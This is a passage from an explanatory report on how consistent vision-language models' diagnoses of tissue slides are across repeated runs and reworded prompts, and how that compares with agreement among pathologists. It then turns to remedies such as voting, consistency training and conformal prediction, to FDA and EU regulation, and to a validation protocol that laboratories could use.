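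The breast study caused a dispute over the same issue. Atypia and carcinoma in situ made up 60% of its cases because the researchers wanted precise estimates for these difficult diagnoses. Halasey's *A highly criticized JAMA study raises public anxiety and professional frustration* reports that pathologists objected because the results seemed to suggest that nearly a quarter of breast biopsy diagnoses might be wrong. The overall agreement of 75.3% does not apply to routine work, but the low agreement on atypia doesn't depend on how many such cases the test included. A later analysis, reported in the ASCO Post, estimated that an expert panel would downgrade half of the atypia diagnoses made in practice.

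### What pathologists do when they are unsure

In the breast study by Elmore and colleagues, participants said they would want a second opinion for 36% of readings. These readings matched the reference 63% of the time, compared with 82% for the rest, and included just over half of all the disagreements with the reference.

This yes/no answer separates matching diagnoses from the others with an AUROC of about 0.62, similar to the better confidence measures for models on pathology questions, though the tasks were different. Pathologists' doubt is therefore informative but far from reliable. In nearly half of the disagreements, they did not want a second opinion.

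In practice, a pathologist who is unsure can show the slide to a colleague or order another stain before signing the report. *Assessment of Second-Opinion Strategies for Diagnoses of Cutaneous Melanocytic Lesions* tests a procedure for skin biopsies in which a second pathologist reads the slide and, if the two disagree, a third reads it too. The majority diagnosis then stands, or the middle one if all three differ.

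For the breast biopsy that divided 27 pathologists, a single reader had a 48% chance of diagnosing atypia, and the three-reader procedure would raise that to 67%. The procedure works well here because atypia is both the most common answer and the middle one. If the reference diagnosis had been carcinoma in situ, which 5 of the 27 chose, the procedure would lower the chance of matching it from 19% to 8%.

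The calculation assumes that each reader works independently. In a study described by the University of Washington, 149 pathologists read skin biopsies twice, more than a year apart. On the second reading, they saw another doctor's diagnosis for some of the cases, and it influenced their own. A second pathologist's agreement is therefore weaker confirmation if they have already seen the first report.

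A patient's final report may reflect several readings and extra tests, so agreement between single readings probably understates how consistent a laboratory is. It is fair to compare a model's single unaided answer with a pathologist's single unaided reading, but the final report should be compared with a model plus the checks that would surround it.

### When the reference diagnosis is uncertain

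Researchers measure accuracy against a diagnosis they treat as correct, but that diagnosis usually comes from pathologists. The three specialists in the breast study independently gave the same diagnosis for only 75% of the biopsies. Elmore and colleagues also note that no evidence shows the panel's classifications predict patients' outcomes better than the participants' do. In the PD-L1 courses, the experts scored one tumour at 60%, yet 48% of the participants put it below the 50% cut-off.

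Following the patient does not always show which diagnosis was correct. *Diagnostic interobserver variability of atypia assessment in columnar cell lesions* describes ten breast biopsies that 13 specialists from the UK and Ireland reviewed after a local group of pathologists could not agree on them. In all ten cases, doctors later removed more tissue with a vacuum-assisted needle and found no remaining atypia, and the next annual mammogram was normal. These results do not show whether the original biopsy contained atypia, because the biopsy may have removed all of the atypical tissue.

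Errors in the reference diagnoses distort a model's accuracy. For a question with two possible answers, suppose a model's true accuracy is a, a share e of the reference labels is wrong, and the two kinds of error are independent. Then

measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

If 10% of the labels are wrong, a perfect model scores 90%, and a model that is right 90% of the time scores 82% if its errors are independent of the label errors. But a model trained on labels from the same experts may repeat their mistakes, and its measured accuracy could then be higher than its true accuracy.

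Wrong labels can make a model's stable, correct answer look like a repeated error, although they do not affect repeatability. For a borderline case, it may be impossible to tell whether the answer is correct or an error. A model that called the disputed breast biopsy benign on every run would be consistently wrong according to the panel, but a third of the pathologists also called it benign.

Elmore and colleagues tested how much the choice of reference diagnosis mattered for skin biopsies. They compared readings with the panel's diagnosis, the most common diagnosis among all participants, and the most common one among participants with specialist skin training. For classes II, III and IV, more than 40% of readings disagreed with the reference, whichever one they used. Test developers could publish every pathologist's diagnosis for such cases alongside the agreed one, so that others can tell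 whether many pathologists or almost none would give the same answer as a model.

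## Can the answers be made more stable?

A laboratory can make a model's answers almost perfectly repeatable by keeping the model, prompt and settings fixed. Making the answers more accurate is harder. Some methods that stabilise answers leave errors uncorrected or make doubtful cases harder to notice.

### Fixing the run

The simplest remedy is to turn off random sampling by using greedy decoding. Fixing the random seed, which makes the software repeat the same random draws, also gives identical answers, but the repeated answer may be an unlikely one. In the earlier breast example, with probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, about one seed in three would always return something other than the most likely answer.

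Many users can't change these settings. Nguyen and colleagues left GPT-4o and o3 at a temperature of 1 because clinicians who don't write code would use them that way.

Rounding differences remain even at temperature 0. "Batch-invariant" server software removes them by adding numbers in the same order regardless of how many requests it is handling, but it is usually slower. A laboratory that runs an open model on its own computer can get much the same effect by processing one request at a time. No histology study appears to have measured how much variation either method removes.

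The model version must also stay fixed. A laboratory can keep a copy of an open model indefinitely, but users of a hosted model depend on the company to label its versions and keep old ones running. Without a version label, a laboratory can't tell whether an update caused changes like those Sinhal and colleagues saw in MedGemma's answers.

Greedy decoding can hide uncertainty because it gives the same diagnosis every time, even when two diagnoses are nearly tied. A laboratory can still identify these cases by recording the probabilities of the leading diagnoses or by sampling a few extra answers.

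Using one standard prompt removes variation in wording, but the choice of prompt still affects accuracy. On the second collection of colon patches, MedGemma's accuracy was 35.3% with the original prompt and ranged from 34.9% to 50.2% with the four paraphrases.

### Taking a majority vote

A majority vote accepts the diagnosis that most of several answers give. If each of five independent answers has a probability p of being right, the chance that at least three are right is

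10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

The table gives the results for one biopsy with two possible diagnoses.

| Chance that a single answer is right | Majority of 5 is right | Majority of 25 is right |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 94% | More than 99% |
| 60% | 68% | 85% |
| 40% | 32% | 15% |

Voting therefore amplifies whichever diagnosis the model already gives most often. It also makes the result more repeatable, but in close cases repeatability improves slowly as more answers are added. If the model gives its most frequent diagnosis 60% of the time, two single answers agree 52% of the time, compared with 57% for two votes of five answers each and 74% for two votes of 25 answers each.

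With more than two possible diagnoses, the correct one can be the most common answer even if the model gives it less than half the time. If a model gives the right diagnosis 40% of the time and splits the rest evenly among three wrong ones, taking the most common answer helps.

The formula applies to the model's chance of success on one particular biopsy, not to its overall accuracy. Suppose a model always gets the same 60 of 100 biopsies right and the other 40 wrong. Voting leaves its accuracy at 60% instead of raising it to 68%. Answers from one model are rarely independent across cases because they share the same training and the same encoding of the image. If the encoder misses a small group of cancer cells, every answer lacks that evidence, whatever the prompt.

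Sinhal and colleagues tested voting on MedGemma, taking the most common label from five prompts. When the prompts gave different instructions, voting was no more accurate than the original prompt on the first collection and 0.7 percentage points more accurate on the second, a difference that could be chance. When the prompts were different wordings of the same instructions, voting raised accuracy by 2.6 points on the first collection and 7.0 on the second.

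Some of the paraphrases did better alone than the vote did. The vote was right on about 43% of patches in one collection and 42% in the other, while the best single wording for each collection was right on 45% and 50%. A laboratory would need labelled images to find that wording, but it could then use one query per patch instead of five. Each query took about 0.7 seconds, so five per patch would take nearly 14 hours for a slide with 14,185 patches (the median in Ge and Qiu's collection) if the server handled them one at a time.

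### Averaging descriptions

Contrastive classifiers can combine several descriptions of each diagnosis with less computation. The software averages the descriptions' embeddings and compares the image with the average. Cheng and colleagues did this with PathLang's nine descriptions of each diagnosis and compared the accuracy with the average accuracy of a single description. The changes in the table are relative, so a rise from 20% to 30% would count as +50%.

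| Task | Models that improved | Models that got worse | Largest gain | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lymph node, metastasis or not | 4 | 5 | BiomedCLIP, +15.1% | QuiltNet, −14.8% |
| Lymph node, 4 levels of extent | 3 | 6 | MUSK, +120.4% | PathGen-CLIP, −71.8% |
| Prostate, 6 grades | 6 | 3 | QuiltNet, +24.9% | MI-Zero, −17.4% |
| Brain, 2 types | 8 | 1 | PLIP, +23.2% | Patho-CLIP, −9.5% |
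| Colon, 6 types | 2 | 7 | PLIP, +32.6% | BiomedCLIP, −50.6% |

Across the 45 combinations of model and task, averaging raised accuracy in 23 and lowered it in 22. Cheng and colleagues suggest that weak descriptions dilute good ones. The largest gain was MUSK's, from 27% to 60% on the extent of metastases, but calling every slide free of cancer would score about 64%.

Once a laboratory has fixed which descriptions to average, users no longer choose a wording, which removes that source of variation. Accuracy still depends on which descriptions are averaged. When the researchers drew smaller sets at random from the nine, accuracy varied widely between draws for most models and tasks.

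### Changing the model

A newer or larger model does not by itself make answers more stable, since o3's answers were less repeatable than GPT-4o's. In *PSF-Med*, Sadanandan and Behzadan found that targeted training reduced answer changes between paraphrases of chest X-ray questions more than using a larger model did. On the 500 questions that produced the most changes across models, GPT-5-mini changed 19.3% of its answers and Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 22.8%.

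Prompts can also include worked examples, such as tissue images with their correct diagnoses. These might make the categories clearer to the model, but the choice and order of examples could also introduce new variation. No histology study appears to have compared answers over repeated runs with and without examples.

Training can directly target agreement between a model's answers to different wordings of the same question. In *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) studied MedGemma 4B's answers to yes/no questions about chest X-rays. For one X-ray, the original model gave "yes" a probability of more than 99.9% when the question was "Is there pleural effusion?" but about 35% when it was "Is pleural fluid present?", which means the same thing.

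The researchers trained a small set of added weights, about 0.1% of the model's total, and left the image encoder unchanged. If P and Q are the model's yes/no probabilities for two wordings and y is the correct answer, training reduced

½[KL(P‖Q) + KL(Q‖P)] + λ[−log P(y) − log Q(y)]

The first part is large when the two wordings give different probabilities. The second, weighted by λ, is large when the model gives the correct answer a low probability. When the researchers used only the first part, the model learned to answer "yes" to every question, which made it perfectly consistent but no more accurate than guessing.

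With both parts, the number of answers that changed fell from 23 to 7 out of 158 test questions (14.6% to 4.4%). Accuracy fell from 84.2% to 82.3%, a loss of three questions that could be due to chance. The method also worked on new images, though less well. On a second collection of X-rays, the share of answers that changed fell from 13.6% to 7.8%, and accuracy rose from 66.4% to 69.4%.

Nobody appears to have tried this on tissue images. It would need an extra check there, because a model can become more stable by relying less on the image. The accuracy term protects against this only if the training questions are hard to answer without the image.

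### Training the confidence

A different kind of training aims to make a model's stated confidence match its accuracy. In *Just how sure are you?*, Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues (2026) asked MedGemma 4B each training question ten times at temperature 1 and used the share of correct answers as the target confidence. If seven answers were right, the target was 70%, and training penalised the squared difference between the model's stated confidence and that target.

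They also asked each question with a black image, with altered answer options, and with both. One part of the training penalised the model if its confidence didn't fall to match its accuracy when the image was missing. Another pulled confidence towards 50% to discourage extreme values, and a third kept the answers close to those of the original model. Because the method is designed to change the model's confidence and leave its answers mostly the same, it should not be expected to make a diagnosis more repeatable.

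Across three sets of medical questions, the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 0.416 to 0.155, and the average AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones rose from 0.549 to 0.693. Most of the rise in AUROC came from the set used for training, where the AUROC reached 0.926. On the hardest set, where the model got about 23% of questions right, the gap fell from 0.656 to 0.184, but the AUROC was only 0.514. The model was less overconfident on that set, but its confidence was no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. These were general medical questions, so the results may not carry over to histology.

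A smaller gap between confidence and accuracy can be misleading, as an experiment by Sinhal and colleagues shows. They rescaled MedGemma's confidence on colon patches without retraining the model, and the gap fell from 0.553 to 0.106. It fell because the rescaling moved every confidence close to 50%, and accuracy was about 40%. A more flexible method cut the gap to 0.011 by giving nearly every patch a confidence of 41%. That matches the average accuracy but doesn't show which patches need a second look.

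For contrastive models, developers can replace the words of a description with numbers learned from labelled images. *Calibration-Aware Prompt Learning for Medical Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that when calibration was one of the training goals, this method made PLIP and BiomedCLIP better calibrated, while accuracy stayed about the same or rose slightly.

### Using a trained classifier instead

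For a narrow task, a laboratory may not need generated text. Sinhal and colleagues trained a simple statistical classifier on PLIP's image embeddings of 19,998 labelled colon patches. It labelled 94.7% of the second collection correctly. On the same patches, PLIP scored 53.8% when it matched images to written descriptions, and MedGemma scored 35.2%.

The classifier takes no prompt and doesn't choose words at random, so it avoids two sources of variation. It is also far more accurate. But it can return only the nine tissue types it learned, and it can't answer a new question or write a report. Differences in staining or scanning could still change its answers.

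### Declining to answer

Conformal prediction replaces a single diagnosis with a set of possible ones. The set is larger when the model's probabilities don't clearly favor one diagnosis. A laboratory can accept the answer when the set contains only one diagnosis and send the case to a pathologist otherwise.

Bozorgtabar, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026), in *LATA*, describe the usual procedure. The laboratory first runs the model on n cases with known diagnoses and gives each a score for how poorly the correct diagnosis fits the model's output. One simple score is 1 minus the probability of the correct diagnosis. If the laboratory will tolerate missing the correct diagnosis in a share α of cases, the cut-off is the score in position

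k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

counting from the lowest. With 144 labelled patches and α = 0.1, k is 131. For a new case, the set contains every diagnosis whose score is no higher than the cut-off. If the cut-off were 0.80, the set would include every diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.20. In the breast example, that means invasive carcinoma and carcinoma in situ, but not the benign change.

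This handles near ties better than greedy decoding does. If two diagnoses have probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, both go into the set, and a tiny change that reverses their order does not alter it. Small changes alter the set only when a diagnosis is close to the cut-off.

The method works on image classifiers and contrastive models in histology. *Uncertainty of Vision Medical Foundation Models* (2026) found that conformal sets contained the correct answer at least as often as guaranteed in all its tests, including those on tissue images, and that more accurate models tended to produce smaller sets. Bozorgtabar and colleagues applied the method to CONCH for colorectal tissue, prostate grading and skin lesions, and to models for eye images and chest X-rays. Their refinement, which adjusts each image's probabilities towards those of similar images, produced smaller sets across the nine tasks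 while maintaining the guaranteed coverage. TRUECAM, a framework published in *Nature Biomedical Engineering* in June 2026, was likewise demonstrated on slide classifiers and not on models that generate text.

The promise applies to the average over all cases, so the sets can miss a rare disease much more often. If 95 of 100 biopsies are benign and 5 are cancer, sets that contain the correct diagnosis for 90 of the benign biopsies and none of the cancers still reach 90%. The promise also doesn't apply separately to the cases a laboratory accepts. Suppose 60 of 100 sets contain a single diagnosis, which is correct in 50 of them, and the other 40 contain every possible diagnosis. The sets include the correct diagnosis 90% of the time, but if the laboratory accepts only the single diagnoses, 83% of those are correct.

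The guarantee also requires new cases to resemble the labelled ones. A different scanner or mix of patients can invalidate it, as can using the same labelled cases both to adapt the model and to set the cut-off.

Free-text answers don't come with a fixed list of diagnoses, so Khanmohammadi and colleagues used a related method that limits the error rate among accepted answers. It includes a safety margin when setting the cut-off for accepting an answer. When they chose a cut-off that kept errors below 20% on the labelled questions without this margin, errors on new questions exceeded 20% in 14 of 36 tests. Errors exceeded that limit in 1 of 20 tests with the margin, and in 12 of 28 when they accepted every answer with a confidence of at least 0.8.

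Treating related answers as independent can also push the error rate above its limit. In the radiology data, five models answered each question. For one confidence measure, 26.9% of answers were accepted when the researchers counted every answer as separate evidence, compared with 6.0% when they counted each question once. Counting every answer separately set a looser cut-off, and the error rate was 20.9%, just over the limit. Patches from one slide are also related, so they raise the same problem.

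When a case is unclear, software could examine the image again, perhaps at higher magnification, before declining to answer. *Look Again Before You Abstain* (2026) tested this on general images. Looking again let the model answer more questions, but a simple version exceeded the promised error limit in almost every test. The rule for when to look again has to be set without using the cases that determine the cut-off for answering.

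### Cost and effect compared

The remedies affect different things, and a laboratory can combine several of them. The figures in the table come from the experiments above and are not directly comparable.

| Remedy | Cost | Effect on variation | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding with a fixed model and prompt | Low, but needs control of the system | Removes nearly all variation between identical requests | Repeats right and wrong answers alike |
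| Majority vote over five prompts | Five times as many queries | Reduces it, least in close cases | 0 to +7 points for MedGemma on colon tissue |
| Averaged descriptions (contrastive models) | Very low | Removes the user's choice of wording | Better in 23 of 45 tests, worse in 22 |
| Training for agreement between wordings | Labelled questions and access to the model's weights | Changed answers fell from 14.6% to 4.4% on chest X-rays | 84.2% before, 82.3% after |
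| Training the stated confidence | Forty answers per training question and access to the weights | Not designed to reduce it | Within 1 point on two new question sets |
| Classifier trained on image features | About 20,000 labelled patches | Removes sampling and wording | 94.7% on colon tissue, compared with 53.8% using descriptions |
| Declining uncertain cases | Labelled local cases and pathologists' time | Sends many close cases to a person | Higher among accepted answers, but few pathology answers qualify |

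## What would a laboratory have to check before using such a model?

A laboratory could use a vision-language model to teach trainees, draft descriptions, give a second reading, sort the day's cases or make the diagnosis itself. The necessary checks depend on the use, because an unstable answer causes different harm in each, and in some uses nobody would notice that the answer was unstable.

### What an unstable answer would do

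If a model used in teaching gives changing answers, a trainee could learn a wrong rule for telling two diseases apart, and trainees are the least able to spot the mistake. The University of Texas Medical Branch in Galveston uses software from the company Ibex that highlights suspicious areas on prostate and breast slides. *Working out AI validation and implementation* (Albert, 2025) reports that residents there get no accounts of their own and that surgical pathology fellows get access only after six months. Teachers open cases with residents and compare the resident's reading with the software's, so an experienced pathologist sees both.

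When a model drafts descriptions of the same slide more than once, much of the variation is harmless rephrasing. The danger is that a finding, such as cancer cells in a blood vessel, appears in one draft but not in the next. The pathologist who signs the report can check every statement in the draft against the slide, but nothing in the draft indicates that a finding is missing.

In a second reading, the model assesses a slide after the pathologist has reached a diagnosis, and the pathologist re-examines the slide if the two disagree. This makes it easy to notice false alarms, but not cancers that both of them miss. Suppose a pathologist overlooks a small cancer that the model would flag on 70% of runs. On the other 30%, the model also calls the slide benign, and the report goes out without another look.

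Galveston also uses its software for triage, ranking slides overnight. Pathologists look at the high-ranked slides first because orders for extra stains close in the late morning. If an unstable model ranked a cancer too low, the stain might arrive a day late. Pathologists could still find the cancer because they read every slide. A laboratory that let the model remove slides from the queue would lose this protection.

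If the model made the primary diagnosis alone, the first person to notice an error might be the surgeon, or the doctor who sees the patient after an untreated cancer has grown. The College of American Pathologists (CAP), which accredits laboratories, opposes using AI this way. "AI tools make predictions. Pathologists make diagnoses," it told a US House subcommittee in February 2026, according to CAP Today's *Pathology and AI* (2026).

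### Asking again, and seeing only one answer

A user who can repeat a question can stop once the model gives the answer they want. In the earlier breast example, the model had a 0.09 probability of answering that the change was benign. A doctor who expected a benign result and asked up to ten times would get one 61% of the time (1 − 0.91¹⁰). If only the final answer were recorded, it would look like independent support for the doctor's view. A laboratory can prevent this by deciding in advance how many times to run the model and how to combine the answers, and by saving every answer.

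GPT-4o changed its diagnosis on a second run for 42% of the mouth and jaw cases, and a pathologist who asked only once could not have known which ones. In *What Language Adds, and at What Cost*, Zhang and colleagues warn that readers can mistake a fluent rationale for evidence. Instead of a single answer, software could show a tally of repeated runs, such as seven for adenocarcinoma, two for dysplasia and one for a polyp. The model can still give the same wrong diagnosis every time, so the tally should not replace the pathologist's own reading.

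The order of the two readings also matters, since pathologists who see another diagnosis first tend to be influenced by it. Paige Prostate, a program that marks suspected cancer in prostate biopsies, shows its result only after the pathologist has examined the whole slide and decided on a diagnosis. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) describes this workflow in its decision summary, republished by the regulatory consultancy Innolitics.

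### What existing pathology software has to show

The FDA rule *Software algorithm device to assist users in digital pathology*, published in the eCFR, covers software that helps pathologists assess whole-slide images. It limits such software to assisting a pathologist who also does a complete standard evaluation. Manufacturers must compare pathologists' performance with and without the software. They must also run a precision study, which measures how results vary between repeated scans, scanners, operators and sites. In that study, they must include the full range of challenging cases and assess precision by agreement between replicates.

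For Paige Prostate, the company scanned 35 slides with cancer and 36 benign slides three times on one scanner. It also scanned them once on each of three scanners, with a different operator for each.

| | Cancer slides | Benign slides |
|---|---|---|
| One scanner: average share of correct results | 99.0% | 94.4% |
| One scanner: correct on all three scans | 34 of 35 | 32 of 36 |
| Three scanners: average share of correct results | 100% | 93.5% |
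| Three scanners: correct on all three scans | 35 of 35 | 30 of 36 |

Paige Prostate is deterministic, so the same image file should always give the same result. The variation came from rescanning the same glass slide. Across the three scanners, the program gave seven wrong results on six benign slides. No slide had more than two wrong results, so each of the six also got a correct result on at least one scanner. The result therefore changed between scanners for 17% of the benign slides (95% CI 8 to 32%), which the average of 93.5% does not show.

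All the errors on that test were false alarms, and a pathologist would have looked at those slides again. In the main accuracy study, which used one scan per slide, the program also missed 9 of 311 cancers and marked the wrong place in 8 more. The share of cancers that 16 pathologists detected was 7.3 percentage points higher with the program than without it, and their specificity hardly changed.

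A laboratory would need to run the same rescanning test on a vision-language model, because greedy decoding doesn't correct for differences between scans. It would also need to test the model with repeated and reworded prompts, which the rule doesn't cover.

### How regulators treat generative models

The FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices on 18 August 2026 and asked for comments by 19 October. Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that the agency had received hundreds of comments by early November. The tests in the discussion paper are proposals, since the paper is not guidance and changes no policy.

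According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), the FDA would judge risk by how independently a product acts and how serious the consequences of a wrong output could be. A model that writes descriptions for a pathologist to check would presumably rank low on independence, while one that diagnosed cancer on its own would rank high on both measures. Under the proposals, testing would cover ten areas, including reliability and calibration. Reliability tests would cover repeated runs, paraphrases, the order of inputs and long conversations. In calibration, false confidence would count as a safety failure. Manufacturers would test the finished product as users receive it, not just the underlying model.

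The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, which sells help with FDA submissions, strongly favours this because a test before launch covers only one version of the model. That is a good reason to monitor but a weak reason to test less beforehand, because monitoring finds errors only after the model has assessed real patients' tissue. Monitoring can automatically detect when the model's answers change, but it can detect a repeated wrong diagnosis only if someone establishes the right one.

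In the European Union, diagnostic software needs a CE mark, which shows that it meets the rules for its type of product. From August 2028, the EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk AI in products that EU safety law already covers, including medical devices such as diagnostic software. Neither set of rules gives laboratories a simple pass mark. Patel, Parwani and Satturwar (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in genitourinary pathology*, found no universal regulatory threshold for sensitivity, specificity or agreement with pathologists.

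### What is cleared, and what pathologists use

No vision-language model that answers questions about tissue appears to have FDA clearance. The authorised pathology tools in the table mark, grade or measure features on slides. Most entries come from Patel and colleagues' December 2025 review. Albert is the source for the HER2 tool, and RegDataLab's *QPN — Software Algorithm Device To Assist Users In Digital Pathology* lists the FDA clearance for Ibex.

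| Software | Status |
|---|---|
| Paige Prostate | FDA authorisation for detecting cancer; CE mark |
| Ibex's Galen Prostate | CE mark; Ibex also has an FDA clearance in the same class as Paige Prostate |
| Prostate tools from Aiforia, Deep Bio, Inify and Indica Labs | CE mark |
| Ibex's HER2 scoring tool | Awaiting an FDA decision in December 2025 |
| Aiosyn NephroPath, for kidney tissue | Research use only |

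SlideChat, Patho-R1 and LLaVA-Med, tested in the experiments above, are research models. The closest product outside pathology is Cognita CXR, a vision-language model that drafts chest X-ray reports. The FDA gave it a breakthrough designation (Hall, *Generative Vision Language Model for Chest X-Ray Gets FDA's Breakthrough Device Designation*, March 2026). The designation speeds up the FDA's work with a company but does not allow the company to sell the product.

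One product with a generative language model has clearance. McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026) reports that UpDoc announced the clearance in June and called its product the first cleared software in which patients interact directly with such a model. According to Innolitics, the language model handles the conversation while a fixed protocol determines the medical decisions, so random sampling does not affect them. Yet in September, MedTech Dive wrote that no device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. McGuireWoods and MedTech Dive may define "on the market" differently.

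Pathologists can try a general chatbot without waiting for a cleared product. Wang and Qiao (2026) surveyed 339 pathologists in mainland China and found that 248 had heard of large language models and 64 of those, or 19% of all respondents, had used one. ChatGPT was the most common choice. Users rated the models' clinical applications more cautiously than non-users did, though the difference was borderline after correction for multiple comparisons. Pathologists who worked more than 43 hours a week were more willing to use the models, but they may also have the least time to check the answers. The survey covered language models in general, so it did not measure how many pathologists had asked one about a tissue image.

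Specialised image software is further along in clinical use than vision-language models. Patel and colleagues report that AI-assisted prostate work saves pathologists at Ohio State University 20 to 25% of their time. That figure is weak evidence of how much time a vision-language model would save, particularly if someone had to check several answers per case.

### Validation in the laboratory's own hands

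Albert reports that a laboratory must do a full local validation even of a tool the FDA has cleared. CAP's AI committee was then writing a guide to the whole process, from development to monitoring, and planned to submit it to a journal in 2026. Until formal guidelines exist, laboratories can use the 15 recommendations in a CAP concept paper by Hanna, Olson and colleagues (2024), *Recommendations for Performance Evaluation of Machine Learning in Pathology*. These include precision studies and sample-size calculations, according to CAP Today's *Pathology informatics selected abstracts*.

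The latest CAP accreditation checklist also adds a requirement that laboratories identify, control and monitor risks in advance. Newitt (2026) explains in *2025 checklist* that CAP wants laboratories to begin this process when they introduce a new method, instrument or workflow. A laboratory could use this process to record who would notice a wrong answer in each use of a model.

The Digital Pathology Association advises laboratories to validate scanners and algorithms separately, so that they can tell which one caused a problem (Silberman, Parwani and colleagues, 2026, *Recommendation Statement for the Validation, Implementation, and Clinical Application of Artificial Intelligence*). In an interview with Allerton (2026, *Is Your Pathology AI Really Ready?*), Silberman adds that the evidence a tool needs should match its clinical risk, and that clinicians sometimes use AI for purposes it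 wasn't validated for. This is a particular risk with chatbots, which accept questions about any organ.

Galveston's validation of the Ibex prostate software is an example of a local test. The department chose 318 slides from its archive, 104 with cancer and 214 benign. They included small cancers, unusual types and benign tissue that resembles cancer. The software rated 91% of the cancers as high probability and the rest as medium, so it missed none. It rated two benign slides as high probability, which gives a specificity of 99%.

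The reported sensitivity and specificity use different cut-offs. Sensitivity is 100% only if a medium rating counts as detecting cancer, while the 99% specificity counts only high ratings as false alarms. Albert's article doesn't give the number of benign slides with a medium rating, so the specificity is unknown when medium ratings also count as positive. Zero missed cancers out of 104 is also compatible with a true miss rate of up to 2.8%. The article describes a single readout per slide, which may be enough for deterministic software but would not test whether a generative model's results are repeatable.

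### A test protocol

The laboratory should first fix the model version, prompt, temperature, scanner, magnification and method of choosing patches, so that it tests the exact set-up it plans to use. It should then put each case through six tests.

| Test | What changes | Desired result |
|---|---|---|
| Identical repeats | Nothing, but the runs take place on different days | The same diagnosis |
| New scans or patches | The scan of the slide, or the random choice of patches | The same diagnosis |
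| Paraphrases | The wording, after a pathologist has confirmed that the meaning is the same | No more changes than with identical repeats |
| Rotated options | The order of the possible diagnoses | No more changes than with identical repeats |
| Missing image | A blank image replaces the tissue | The model declines to diagnose |
| Mismatched image | Tissue with a different diagnosis replaces the original | The diagnosis matches the new tissue |

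Spreading the repeats over several days matters for a hosted model because MedGemma's answers sometimes changed between sessions. The last two tests check whether a model's answers are stable because it ignores the tissue. Zhang and colleagues propose that published evaluations include at least confidence intervals, the random seeds and similar controls.

The laboratory also needs a confirmed diagnosis for each case, and it should report accuracy alongside stability. Ideally, some of its pathologists would read the same cases twice, so that the laboratory can compare the model's consistency with theirs. The test should include borderline cases, for which the laboratory can record whether the model reports the uncertainty each time.

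The laboratory should separate its results for easy, borderline and difficult cases. Pathologists should assign these difficulty levels before anyone runs the model. If the laboratory called a case difficult because the model's answers varied, the model would be inconsistent on difficult cases by definition.

Some changes between diagnoses also have worse consequences than others. In the invented example below, two models each answer the same question twice for 300 breast biopsies. The laboratory's pathologists have weighted each kind of change from 0 to 10 by the harm it could do.

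| Diagnoses from the two runs | Weight | Changes, model A | Changes, model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two different harmless conditions | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Atypia and carcinoma in situ | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| A harmless condition and invasive carcinoma | 10 | 1 | 4 |
| Flip rate | | 4.0% | 1.3% |
| Weighted total | | 16 | 40 |

Model B changes its answer a third as often as model A, but its changes are more dangerous. How much weight to give each kind of change is a matter of judgement, so the laboratory should set the weights before the test and publish the unweighted counts too. Errors that a model repeats consistently don't count as changes, but they need the same weighting.

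### How many cases?

A test with no flips does not prove that the flip rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no flips in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If no diagnoses flip in a test of 300 cases, the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit on the flip rate is 0.99%. The approximation 3/n, where n is the number of cases, gives almost the same answer. A laboratory that handles 20,000 biopsies a year could therefore see no flips in its test and still get up to about 200 unstable cases a year.

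| Independent cases without a flip | 95% upper bound on the flip rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

A laboratory would need 300 cases at each level of difficulty for a bound of 1%, or 900 cases for three levels. If it tested 300 routine cases and only 30 were difficult, the bound for difficult cases would be 9.5%.

If there is one flip, a laboratory needs 473 cases instead of 300 to keep the bound at 1%. It has to choose the number of cases before the test, because adding cases until the result looks acceptable is much like asking a model again until it gives the desired answer.

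More repeats can't make up for too few cases. Ten answers for each of 30 biopsies give 300 answers, but from only 30 patients. Several slides from one patient cause the same problem, which is why the analysis for Paige Prostate's accuracy study left out 119 of 847 slides. Repeats do make the test of each case stricter. If a model has a 90% chance of giving one diagnosis and a 10% chance of giving another, two runs will differ 18% of the time, while ten runs will include both diagnoses 65% of the time. The bound therefore applies only to the number of runs used in the test.

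Running the model may be a small part of the work. If each of the 900 cases needs ten identical repeats, five paraphrases, four rotations and two image tests, that makes 21 queries per case and 18,900 in total. At the 0.7 seconds per query that MedGemma took for a single patch, they would take less than four hours. Whole-slide models would need much longer, and Zhang and colleagues put these models' memory needs at 40 to 80 gigabytes per slide. Rescanning glass slides and confirming 900 diagnoses would take staff far more time.

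### Testing again after an update

The laboratory should keep its test cases and use them to compare the old and new versions case by case after each update, with two runs of the old version as a baseline. Paige Prostate's developers avoided unplanned changes by locking the version they had tested.

Some laboratories already monitor AI tools after introducing them. Albert reports that the University of Pittsburgh runs daily controls on software that measures antibody stains and checks its models monthly against their original output. Innolitics has proposed nightly tests to detect when a supplier changes a model without notice.

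A small daily set of control cases would catch a serious failure but could easily miss a subtle one. If an update changed 2% of diagnoses, 20 randomly chosen control cases would include at least one changed answer only 33% of the time. Raising that to 95% would take about 150 cases, assuming the model otherwise always repeats its answers. Diagnoses are most likely to change when the model's top two had similar probabilities, so a laboratory could detect an update sooner by including such cases.
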